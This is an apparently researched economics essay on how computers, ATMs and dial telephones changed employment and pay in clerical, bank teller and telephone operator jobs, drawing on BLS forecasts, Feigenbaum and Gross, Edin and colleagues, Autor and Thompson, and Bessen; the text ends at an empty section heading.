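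Their forecast for secretaries was more accurate. The model projected that the group would shrink by 7 per cent between 1982 and 1995. It had 4.95 million members in 1982, so it must have included typists and stenographers. In the BLS counts, the three occupations together went from 4.14 million in 1984 to 4.17 million in 1995. Their assumption about how quickly word processors would spread was also reasonable, since 77 per cent of secretaries were using computers by 1989. The error was in how much labour each machine would save, or in how much extra typing people would want.

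They were much less accurate for office machine operators, whose employment the model projected would fall by 72 per cent. The closest BLS categories are data entry keyers, computer operators, and people who run duplicating, mailing and other office machines. Together these groups grew by 20 per cent between 1984 and 1995. The categories do not match exactly, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

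### The National Research Council and the BLS

Clerical work was a major source of jobs for women. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, set up a panel on technology and women's employment. Its report, *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), drew on the history of telephone operators, printing workers, information and data processors, shop clerks and nurses to judge what women could expect over the following decade. The panel also asked Hunt and Hunt to review past trends in clerical employment and existing forecasts.

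Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that automation would cause a significant decline in clerical jobs. They attributed the gloomier forecasts to exaggerated claims about the productivity of existing machines or to excessive optimism about future ones. They did not expect much growth either, and thought computers would eliminate routine "back office" jobs first. They were right that clerical employment would not decline by 1995, but it grew by about a fifth, almost as fast as total employment.

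For each industry, the BLS forecast total employment and multiplied it by the share of jobs it expected each occupation to hold. Analysts adjusted those shares to allow for new technology. Some of the resulting forecasts for individual clerical occupations were very good and others were very bad.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1984 | BLS forecast change to 1995 | Actual change to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
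| Secretaries | 3,050,000 | +10% | +12% |
| Typists and word processors | 922,000 | +3% | −28% |
| Data entry keyers | 369,000 | 0% | +12% |
| File clerks | 223,000 | +3% | +31% |
| Stenographers | 172,000 | −41% | −39% |
| Adjustment clerks | 130,000 | +22% | +196% |
| Bill and account collectors | 112,000 | +28% | +131% |

The BLS forecast the number of secretaries and stenographers almost exactly, but it expected the number of typists to rise slightly and overestimated it by 292,000 jobs. Its economists knew that word processors made typists faster. They seem to have underestimated how soon managers would type for themselves, the same kind of mistake they made about drafters. By the mid-1990s they were forecasting a decline for typists, after the occupation had lost more than a quarter of its jobs.

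The BLS was generally reluctant to forecast job losses. It had forecast declines in only 37 of the 117 occupations that shrank between 1984 and 1995. It also underestimated the growth of professional and managerial jobs, by 15 and 13 percentage points respectively. Its forecasts for individual occupations erred most in estimating each occupation's share of an industry's jobs, which is the part that depends on judgements about technology.

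These counts also complicate the story of the spreadsheet's effect on jobs, because they show the numbers of bookkeeping clerks and accountants both growing by about 10 per cent between 1984 and 1995, less than half as fast as total employment. The household survey shows a quarter of clerks' jobs disappearing, but that loss is less certain than the fall in clerks' share of employment, which appears in both sources.

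### A decline that came late

In 1988 a researcher named Kling argued that people had exaggerated the demise of clerical work, which had grown from 5.5 per cent of US jobs in 1900 to 21.7 per cent in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clerical Workers’ Demise Exaggerated, Study Says*. This was a sensible view given the evidence at the time, but the clerical share of jobs never got much higher.

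Dillender and Forsythe use census data to track a narrower group, office and administrative support occupations. Its share of employment rose from under 12 per cent in 1950 to nearly 17 per cent in 1980, then fell to below 13 per cent by 2016. By 2019 it was back at its 1950s level, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of their paper. Total employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so there were still roughly 15 per cent more of these jobs in 2015 than in 1980.

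Leontief and Duchin's figures imply that clerical workers would fall from 16.8 per cent of employment in 1982 to 12.4 per cent in 1995. Office support jobs reached about that share some twenty years later. The comparison is rough, because Leontief and Duchin counted cashiers as clerical workers and the census group excludes them. But it suggests that the forecast, which would have looked wrong in 1995, was more wrong about timing than about direction.

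### Software and office jobs after 2007

Dillender and Forsythe tried to isolate the effect of software on office jobs from 2007 to 2016, when most offices already had word processors and were adding other programs. They counted the types of software mentioned in each of more than eight million online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs, using a list of 821 product and program names.

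Dillender and Forsythe first compared advertisements for the same job title at the same employer in the same area. When an advertisement listed one more type of software than before, the employer also asked for about 0.12 years more experience and was more likely to want a college degree. More generally, advertisements that listed more software also listed more tasks from accounting, law and human resources, and more writing and research, but they still listed typing and clerical duties. The researchers could not tell how much of the week each task took, and an employer could easily leave typing on the list after it had shrunk to an hour a day.

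The second part of the study examined employment and pay across whole local labour markets. Simply comparing areas could mislead, because firms might adopt software faster where graduates are plentiful or the local economy is doing well. Dillender and Forsythe therefore predicted each area's adoption from two things that local conditions in those years could hardly affect: the area's mix of industries in 2000 and how fast office occupations had adopted software in the rest of the country. An area with many banks and insurance companies, which employ a lot of office staff, would have high predicted adoption even if local firms were struggling.

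A rise in software use of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas in 2007, cut the share of local workers in office support by about one percentage point, or roughly 7 per cent of those jobs. The proportion of the remaining office staff with degrees rose by between 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 15 per cent. Pay rose by more than 3 per cent for office staff with degrees. It fell by an estimated 2 per cent or slightly less for those without, a change small enough to be due to chance.

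Total employment rose by about one percentage point of the working-age population, and nearly all the gain went to women with degrees. Forsythe told the Illinois News Bureau that the gain came from growth in the white-collar jobs that office staff support. Women without degrees, who held many of the old office jobs, earned about 5 per cent less where software use rose by one standard deviation. The study did not follow individuals, so it cannot show what happened to workers who lost their jobs.

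The method works only if areas with many banks and insurers had no other reason to develop differently, and they probably did. Areas with high predicted adoption were already larger and growing faster. When Dillender and Forsythe left out areas with more than a million people, the fall in office support jobs and the rise in graduates remained, but the gain in total employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that software reduced office support work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it created other jobs nearby.

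Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of software use. They describe only vacancies, so firms with high staff turnover count for more, and many employers do not mention Word because they assume everyone can use it.

Forsythe expected office support to keep shrinking, but thought the remaining workers would be safer from future automation because their jobs now included more kinds of tasks. This was a reasonable forecast when each program did one or two things. But a single AI language model can now do all the tasks that employers had been adding, such as writing, research and data analysis.

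## Bank tellers and telephone operators

Secretaries outlasted typists because typing was only part of their job. Handing out cash was likewise only part of a bank teller's job, so cash machines did not eliminate tellers. The United States had about as many of them in 2010 as in 1980. Local telephone operators spent most of their time connecting calls, until dial telephones automated that task. In the cities that switched to dial between the world wars, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

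Besides counting operators' jobs, economists have followed individual women through the census, so they can separate what happened to operators who lost their jobs from what happened to women who were still at school when the jobs disappeared.

### Cash machines and new branches

Before automated teller machines (ATMs), a customer withdrawing cash queued at a counter, where a teller checked the account, counted out the notes and recorded the withdrawal. ATMs do all three. Tellers still accept cheques, prepare money orders, exchange currency, sort out mistakes and recommend loans or savings products.

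Banks could therefore run a branch with fewer tellers. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen reported that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 per cent.

Together, these figures imply a small loss of jobs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employed 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employed about 1,860. New branches replaced most of the urban jobs that the machines removed.

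Nationally, the number of tellers was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Total employment grew by about 40 per cent over that period, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by more than a quarter. Banks also hired more loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists as branch work moved from handling transactions to looking after customers.

Bessen gave a more favourable figure in 2016, calculating that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had risen by 2.0 per cent a year since 2000, while the labour force grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Part of the growth in tellers was a recovery, because bank employment had fallen through the 1990s after the savings and loan crisis, in which many American mortgage lenders failed.

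Deregulation is the main rival explanation for the new branches. For much of the twentieth century, many states restricted where a bank could open branches, and some allowed each bank only one office. States relaxed these rules from the 1970s, and in 1994 Congress let banks open branches across state lines. Banks would probably have opened more branches after these changes even without ATMs. Bessen mentions deregulation as a partial cause of the surge in bank employment up to the early 1980s, but he does not separate its effect on the number of branches from that of ATMs.

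A rough calculation suggests that cash machines were not the only cause of the increase in branches. If tellers made up a third of the cost of running a branch, cutting their number from 20 to 13 would lower that cost by about 12 per cent, before the bank paid for the machines. The elasticity of branch numbers with respect to cost would have to be almost 3 for that saving alone to produce 43 per cent more branches. Such a strong response is possible, because a new branch can take customers from a rival's, but deregulation probably explains a good part of the increase. If so, cash machines would have substantially reduced the number of tellers under the old rules, and the example is weaker evidence that automation preserves jobs.

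### Mobile banking

The number of American bank offices has fallen since June 2009, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2020). It fell by about 12 per cent in six years, from 86,364 in June 2019 to a little over 76,000 in June 2025, the date of the FDIC's latest annual survey.

Teller jobs have fallen faster than forecast. There were 520,000 in 2014, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected about 480,000 in 2024, according to an article in PaymentsJournal. The latest count, in the BLS's *Tellers*, is 339,200 for 2025. That is a fall of 35 per cent in eleven years, more than four times the loss forecast for 2014 to 2024. Total employment grew by more than a tenth over the same eleven years, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about 40 per cent.

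The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a smaller fall of nearly 30 per cent since 2010, probably because it uses a different data series. It also reports that job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two thirds.

Customers can now pay in a cheque by photographing it with a phone, and they can check a balance or move money from anywhere. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank, describes research that links these services to branch closures. Branches are valuable to banks mainly because they attract deposits, and many depositors realised they no longer needed a bank nearby. Closures then rose sharply, especially at large banks, which offer better online services.

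The number of tellers fell at nearly twice the annual rate of the number of branches, which suggests that each remaining branch also needs fewer tellers. The BLS expects this to continue. Newer ATMs can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and a teller on a video link can serve customers at several branches. The BLS forecasts that teller employment will fall by a further 13 per cent by 2035, to 294,500 jobs, while total employment grows by 3 per cent.

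The number of bank branches has stopped falling, at least for now. American Banker's *The more things change* (2026) reports a net loss of about 400 branches in 2025, after banks closed more than 5,000 in 2021 and 2022. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) counts 261 openings and 248 closures in that quarter, the third small net gain in a row. These gains are unlikely to bring back many teller jobs, because banks are still closing the small supermarket counters that mostly handled routine transactions and opening full branches where customers can discuss their finances in private.

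People often cite the cash machine as evidence that automating a job need not reduce the number of people who do it. This was true of the absolute number of tellers for about thirty years, long enough for someone who was 35 in 1980 to work as a teller until retirement. But in the eleven years after 2014, the occupation lost a third of its jobs.

A defender of the example can fairly say that phones, not ATMs, caused the later fall in teller jobs, but this defense also limits the example. The number of tellers stayed roughly stable after ATMs arrived only because banks opened more branches, so the jobs became vulnerable when customers stopped needing branches. This differs from weaving, where demand for cloth became saturated, because people still make plenty of payments but no longer need a teller for them.

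Bessen's wider evidence has the same gap. He suggested the ATM might be "more a representative example than an exception", because occupations that used computers more also grew faster. The average effect was about 1.7 per cent a year, or 0.45 per cent after allowing for the work that computer-using occupations took from others. He measured the share of workers in an occupation who use a computer on the job. He left out self-service, such as the airport kiosk that moved work from ticket agents to passengers, because he saw no particular reason to expect it to cause major job losses overall. Mobile banking is also self-service, and it affected tellers more than the cash machine did.

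### The switch to dial telephones

In a manual telephone exchange, the lines of up to 10,000 subscribers ended at a switchboard, and an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into the right socket. The work grew faster than the number of telephones because each new subscriber could call everybody already on the network, and in a large city a call often passed through several operators.

With dial service, callers dialed numbers themselves instead of asking an operator to connect them. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved switches that connected the two lines. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, estimated in the 1910s that dial equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent.

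Automatic switching equipment existed by the early 1890s, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not replace its last manual switchboards until 1978, according to the Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Almost every other part of AT&T's business depended on how operators connected calls, so the company had to adapt its whole system before it could automate that one task. The equipment also paid for itself only in larger markets until the technology improved.

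Feigenbaum and Gross studied the effect on workers in a separate paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women in 1920, and about 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. Telephone companies wanted alert high-school graduates with a pleasant voice, and paid them about as much as typists earned. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year.

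The national count of operators understates how far jobs for beginners fell in the 1930s. Telephone companies employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number grew in the 1920s because the network was expanding, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930. It fell by 16 per cent in the 1930s, as the share with dials rose to 60 per cent. Companies kept experienced operators for the harder calls and stopped hiring beginners. The number of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell by around 60 per cent, from about 108,000 in 1930 to 42,000 in 1940.

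### Operators ten years later

A telephone company spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service, then switched it over in a few minutes. Most cities of up to 100,000 people changed in a single cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates of these cutovers in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of this size, of which 261 switched by 1940.

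This let them compare cities that had switched to dial service with similar cities that had not yet done so. A city's size was by far the best predictor of when it switched, and they adjusted for it, but the timing also depended a good deal on chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939.

Following individual women from one census to the next was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the website FamilySearch, where amateur genealogists had already matched their ancestors' census records under both surnames. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with other working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighbourhoods.

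The table shows how a cutover changed an operator's chances ten years later, in percentage points.

| Age before the cutover | Still an operator at a telephone company | Still in paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |
| All ages | −8.1 | −3.6 |

Even without a cutover, only about a quarter of the women would still have been operators ten years later. The cutover removed roughly a third of that quarter. The oldest group lost the most. These women had often made a career of the job, and more than half of those the cutover displaced were no longer working. The estimated falls in paid work among the two younger groups are small enough that they could be due to chance.

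Operators who still had jobs ten years later worked in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have worked in. Few had found other work at the telephone company or on a private switchboard. Because the census did not record wages before 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross estimated pay from the typical 1940 earnings of women in each occupation. The estimate therefore misses any pay cut within an occupation.

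An earlier US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found similar problems only a year after they lost their jobs. By then, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, such as shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

The genealogical method misses most operators, since only about a third appeared in a family tree and only half of those had a record attached for the next census. The sample probably over-represents people with many interested descendants. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted it to match the full population of operators. They also got similar results when they kept only women whose marital status had not changed, the group that older methods could follow.

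### Young women who came later

Women who reached working age after a cutover fared much better. In cities that switched, the proportions of young, white, American-born women who were working, in school or married hardly changed. Operators' share of this group's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, but gains of 0.8 points in restaurant work and 0.5 points in secretarial work made up for nearly all of the loss.

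Some of these jobs were worse than operating a switchboard. Women in their early twenties moved mostly into secretarial work, which paid about as much. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of this age group's occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

The finding that employment did not fall is also imprecise. The number of operator jobs lost was small compared with the whole labour market for young women, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the loss. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out the possibility that every lost job left one more young woman without work. They have stronger evidence that employment grew in particular occupations, because those increases are measurable and close to the number of jobs lost.

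The new jobs came from employers who had little to do with telephones. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers had wanted stenographers but had been competing with the telephone company for the same young women. Cheaper or faster calls did not create the jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dial service, and it saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

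This happened only where other employers were hiring. Cutovers reduced young women's employment in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and they did more harm in manufacturing cities, where factories mostly hired men. Office work was also growing quickly across the country. When an occupation shrinks during a slump, or while similar jobs are shrinking, people who enter the workforce later have fewer alternatives.

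The same machine can therefore affect current workers and later entrants very differently. A 30-year-old operator had spent years learning a skill that only her city's telephone company would pay much for, while a 14-year-old girl had no such skill to lose and could take a typing course. A study of only young women's employment rate would have found no harm, and a study of only displaced operators would have exaggerated the harm to everyone else.

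When an occupation shrinks slowly, the harm can instead fall on people trying to enter it. The BLS expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year to 2035, all of them to replace people who leave. Banks could meet the forecast decline without layoffs by replacing six of every seven tellers who leave. Existing tellers would keep their jobs, but new applicants would have fewer openings, which is also the worry about young software workers today.

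Growth in related jobs may not help tellers or telephone operators much. The median loan officer earns $76,690, compared with $43,030 for a teller, but loan officers usually need a degree, and tellers need only a high-school diploma.

### Earnings in declining occupations

Telephone operators lost their jobs abruptly, and the surviving records are limited. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses much better data on people in occupations that declined more gradually. It follows people who were working in 1985 until 2013, using Swedish government registers that record everybody's earnings and employment each year. Its main results are for those aged 25 to 36 in 1985, who were old enough to have settled into an occupation and too young to retire before 2013.

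The study of Swedish employees counted an occupation as declining if its American equivalent had lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016, according to the BLS handbook. The American list, which included typists, drafters and telephone operators, was more detailed than the Swedish statistics for later years. About 13 per cent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in an occupation that went on to decline.

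People in these occupations had on average less schooling than other workers, so some of the differences in a simple comparison could have existed before the decline. Edin and colleagues therefore compared people of the same sex and similar age, education, region and earnings in 1985. Their strictest comparison was also limited to people with similar kinds of jobs in similar industries. The people compared also had similar test scores from military service and similar parental incomes, although the researchers had not matched them on either.

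| Loss relative to similar workers, 1986–2013 | Average worker | Lowest-paid third of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | 2–5% | 8–11% |
| Time in employment | 2–6 months | 1.2–1.4 years |

The lower figures in each range generally come from the strictest comparison. An average loss of 2 to 5 per cent over 28 years equals between one and a little over two years of a worker's starting pay. That loss is modest when spread over a career, though it would be large if it came all at once. Annual losses were greater during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

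By 2013 only 29 per cent of the whole sample were still in the occupation they had held in 1985. Starting in a declining occupation roughly halved the chance of staying in it. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for just under a tenth.

The lowest-paid third lost several times as much as the average worker. If people could change occupation freely, the best-paid should lose the most, since the best typists would lose the premium for their skill when typing disappears, while the worst could earn almost as much elsewhere. Edin and colleagues think the lowest-paid lost more because changing occupation is hard and more able workers find a new job faster.

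These comparisons measure losses relative to workers in other occupations, many of whom probably gained from the same technologies. The researchers therefore regard the figures as an upper limit on how much worse off the decline left people on average. However, the main sample leaves out older workers, who were hit hardest among the operators, and this could make the figures too low. A separate analysis found that middle-aged workers in declining occupations retired slightly earlier.

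Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept the losses down. But Edin and colleagues had earlier found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precise data. The slow pace of decline probably helped in both countries, because employers with decades to adjust can shrink an occupation through retirements and reduced hiring. The average losses were generally smaller than those that other studies find after mass layoffs.

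## Why pay and employment moved in opposite directions: accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Workers in declining occupations lost earnings on average, but pay in a shrinking occupation does not always fall. The pay of desktop publishers and drafters, for example, kept up with prices as their numbers fell. Falling demand alone cannot easily explain this, because it should reduce pay and employment together.

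Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the pattern by asking who can still do a job once software has taken over part of it. Their main examples are accounting clerks, who recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, and inventory clerks, who checked stock, kept lists of it and computed prices. Most of this work followed fixed rules, and computers took over much of it in both occupations.

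| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Total employment grew by more than half over the same 38 years, so accounting clerks' share of all jobs fell by more than half, while inventory clerks' share rose by about three quarters. Average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose by only about 10 per cent and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30 per cent. Accounting clerks earned less than inventory clerks in 1980 but 46 per cent more in 2018.

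Higher demand for an occupation's work usually raises both employment and pay. If pay falls while employment grows, a more likely cause is that more people have become able to do the work. Warehousing boomed as online shopping grew, but that alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay. Weaker unions and a minimum wage that fell behind inflation may also have held their pay down.

### The hardest task and who can do the job

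In Autor and Thompson's model, a job combines easy and hard tasks, and the same person has to do all of them. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for instance, because only the traveller knows what each payment was for. Expertise is the specialised knowledge that a task requires. A worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, so the hardest task that people still do determines who can enter the job.

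Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, 100 at each level of expertise from 1 to 10. An inventory clerk there has to count boxes, which anybody can do, and compute prices, which takes level 6 or higher, so only 500 people qualify. If a program computes the prices, all 1,000 qualify. More people take the job, and its pay falls.

An accounting clerk in the same town spends half the day copying entries, which takes level 3, and half tracing discrepancies, which takes level 7. Once software does the copying, each clerk can trace twice as many discrepancies. Whether clerks then earn more depends on how much more work customers buy when the price falls. If the number of clerks stays the same and demand elasticity is 2, the price has to fall by 29 per cent before customers buy all the extra work, and each clerk brings in 41 per cent more money. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 75 per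 cent, and each clerk brings in half as much as before. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one in every occupation, so in their model the clerks' pay rises.

The model therefore predicts that removing an occupation's hard tasks lowers its pay and raises its employment, and that removing its easy tasks raises its pay and lowers its employment relative to other occupations. Employment falls only in relative terms because tracing discrepancies still takes level 7, so the same 400 people in the town qualify. In the formal model, the number of accounting clerks stays constant while easier jobs expand, so the model cannot explain the loss of half a million jobs.

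Autor and Thompson argue more loosely that a job with a larger share of hard tasks is harder to enter. This is plausible, since an employer might once have kept a clerk who copied quickly but traced errors slowly, and would have less use for that clerk now. They also acknowledge that faster clerks may simply have met all the demand for their work. That explanation fits bookkeeping well, since lower costs created little extra work for clerks.

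Saturated demand would not by itself raise pay, but the least skilled clerks may have left first, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. The same perhaps happened with desktop publishers and drafters. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who held each job from changes in what the job paid. Both seemed to matter, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

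Taxi drivers resemble the inventory clerks. Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that drivers once had to know local streets well. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which lowered pay and led to many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps arrived in the same period and also brought in drivers, so navigation was probably not the only cause.

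Automation's effects on pay and employment can also reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* describes how scanners and inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, which let Amazon hire huge numbers of people. Amazon now aims to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. If the robots take over the lifting and carrying, the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

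### Measuring expertise from the words in job descriptions

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to know how hard each task was and which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They used two government inventories of job tasks, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles from 1977 and its successor, O\*NET, from 2018.

Autor and Thompson judged difficulty from the vocabulary of each task description. People tend to use a specialised word when it saves a long explanation, so a word that is rare in general reading and confined to one subject is a sign of expertise. "Elasticity" is such a word because it nearly always concerns economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in all kinds of writing. They took the frequencies of 140,000 words from a guide to school and college texts, corrected the scores of rare words that children nevertheless know, and averaged the scores for each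 task and then for each occupation.

The scores are a reasonable guide to pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. For comparison, proofreaders and electricians, who are a quarter and three quarters of the way up the workforce when ranked by score, are 1.3 standard deviations apart. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference in pay was about 14 per cent in 1980 and 17 per cent in 2018. The essay *Beyond Job Displacement* overstates this difference by giving the range as 16 to 31 per cent after allowing for education.

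Individual scores can be badly wrong. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, because dentistry has a larger technical vocabulary. Managers score too low because their job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". These errors matter less in comparisons of the same occupation in two different years.

The two inventories describe the same tasks in different words. To match them, Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. They treated close matches as the same task, and set the cut-off after checking 600 matches by hand. In this comparison, file clerks had stopped operating keypunch machines by 2018 and had started typing data into a computer system. The first change raised the average difficulty of their tasks,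 and the second lowered it by slightly more.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows their estimates for each kind of change over a decade, with the other held constant.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of its tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
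| Number of its tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

As predicted, occupations that came to need more expertise on average paid more and shrank relative to others, and those that came to need less did the opposite. Occupations that gained tasks, however, gained both pay and jobs.

However, changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. Across all clerical occupations, expertise rose by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, which at the estimated rate would have cut employment by less than 2 per cent a decade. To explain the whole 32 per cent fall in employment of accounting clerks, their expertise would have had to rise about six times as fast as the clerical average. Some single occupations did change that quickly, but other causes, such as saturated demand,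 probably explain much of the fall.

These comparisons do not show whether automation caused the changes. For a stronger test, Autor and Thompson predicted the effects of computers from the tasks occupations involved in 1977. They had an AI model, GPT-4.1, classify every task as routine or not, then checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 89. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to a third in 2018. They also calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. It would rise for accounting clerks, because most of their routine tasks were easy, and fall for inventory clerks.

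Pay followed these predictions, growing about 5 per cent more per decade for each standard deviation of expertise that an occupation was predicted to gain. This is the best evidence for the model, because pay after 1980 could not have influenced a list of tasks written in 1977. It is not conclusive, since occupations with demanding non-routine tasks might have prospered anyway as employers paid more for expertise of all kinds.

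The employment result is much more fragile. In the full sample of 300 occupations, predicted gains in expertise had no measurable effect on the number of jobs. Autor and Thompson then left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Among the remaining 296, each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise was associated with about 15 per cent fewer jobs per decade. They attribute the four collapses to automation and foreign trade, and acknowledge that these cases do not fit a model in which people always keep some of the tasks.

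Both versions of this test omit typists, bank tellers and postal carriers. GPT-4.1 had classified all their tasks as routine, so Autor and Thompson had no remaining tasks whose expertise they could measure. The test therefore leaves out some of the occupations that office technology changed most. Classifying all of an occupation's tasks as routine does not mean that machines will soon do them all, since people still deliver the post.

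### Computer use and the growth of occupations

Bessen compared computer use with job growth from 1980 to 2013, but did not measure how hard tasks were. His comparison relied on the household survey, which asked adults in six years between 1984 and 2003 whether they used a computer directly at work.

The share who said yes in each occupation correlates moderately (0.45) with official ratings of how automated the job is. This measure misses computers that people do not recognise as computers. For example, a cashier at a computerised till may answer no.

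On average, 42 per cent of the workers in an occupation used computers. The table shows how much faster hours worked grew in an occupation with that share than in one where nobody used computers.

| What Bessen allowed for | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| The occupation's own computer use | 1.06% |
| Also how easily its work can move abroad | 1.74% |
| Own computer use and that of other workers in the industry | 0.11% |
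| Also how easily its work can move abroad | 0.45% |
| Also differences between broad industries | 0.13% |

The first two estimates are large compared with the average occupation's growth of 1.2 per cent a year. But most of the benefit disappeared once Bessen counted the work that these occupations took from others in the same industry. Of the three lower figures, only 0.45 per cent is clearly different from zero. His results are good evidence that computers did not cause large overall job losses, but weak evidence that they added jobs.

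Employment also shifted between occupations, which the average doesn't show. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, 70 per cent of workers used computers, compared with 17 per cent in the worst-paid quarter. Computer use was associated with employment growth in middle- and high-wage occupations and with employment losses of about 0.43 per cent a year in low-wage ones.

Bessen describes his analysis as "not strictly causal". Well-paid graduate occupations used computers most, and they might have grown quickly anyway. He found that high computer use in one decade predicted growth in the next, while growth did not predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that growth led to computer use, but a third factor, such as rising demand for professional services, could have produced the same pattern.

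In another, less reassuring check, Bessen found that occupations where computer use rose fastest did not grow measurably faster than others. He takes this as support for his assumption that people who already use computers keep benefiting from better software, but it could also mean that the occupations that took up computers had been growing for other reasons. He cites two studies with stronger causal evidence, one of small British firms and one of the spread of broadband in Norway. Both found that the technology helped better-paid office and professional work and reduced lower-paid office work, much as his own results suggest.

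### Pay gaps within an occupation

Computer use was also associated with wider pay differences among people doing the same job. Bessen estimates that from 1990 to 2013 it accounted for about 45 per cent of the growth in the pay gap between the 90th percentile of all workers and the median, and about 38 per cent of the growth in the gap between the median and the 10th percentile.

He attributes this to the cost of learning. Suppose new software raises any worker's output by 20 per cent, and learning to use it costs the equivalent of $6,000 a year. Someone who earns $40,000 would gain $8,000 and so learns it, but someone in the same job who earns $20,000 would gain only $4,000 and does not. The better-paid worker's earnings rise from twice the other's to 2.4 times.

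If this explanation is right, occupations that use computers should also hire more skilled people. The share of graduates did rise faster in those occupations, even in ones that rarely required a degree. Bessen found that among computer-using occupations, the share of graduates rose most where pay was also rising, which would be unlikely if graduates were just taking worse jobs because there were too many of them. He also found little sign that a few stars in fields such as entertainment and law were responsible for the wider gaps.

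### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both studies, people with more skill generally gained more from computers. Neither study tracks the same workers over time, so the better-paid accounting clerks of 2018 may be largely different people from the clerks of 1980.

Two findings about occupations that come to need more skill seem to conflict, but both can be right. Bessen found that occupations with many computer users took on more graduates and also grew. Autor and Thompson found that occupations whose tasks became harder shrank relative to others. An occupation can gain new tasks while its work becomes harder. By Autor and Thompson's estimates, an occupation that gained 10 per cent more tasks and needed 0.1 standard deviations more expertise over a decade would have about 9 per cent more jobs than otherwise, and about 5 per cent higher pay.

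The two papers also treat demand differently. Bessen's theory allows customers to respond strongly or weakly to lower prices, but his main estimate assumes the same response for every occupation. Autor and Thompson rule out a weak response. Both approaches therefore explain bookkeeping poorly. Accounting clerks used computers heavily, so by Bessen's average estimate their employment should have held steady or grown.

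### When one tool takes over easy and hard tasks

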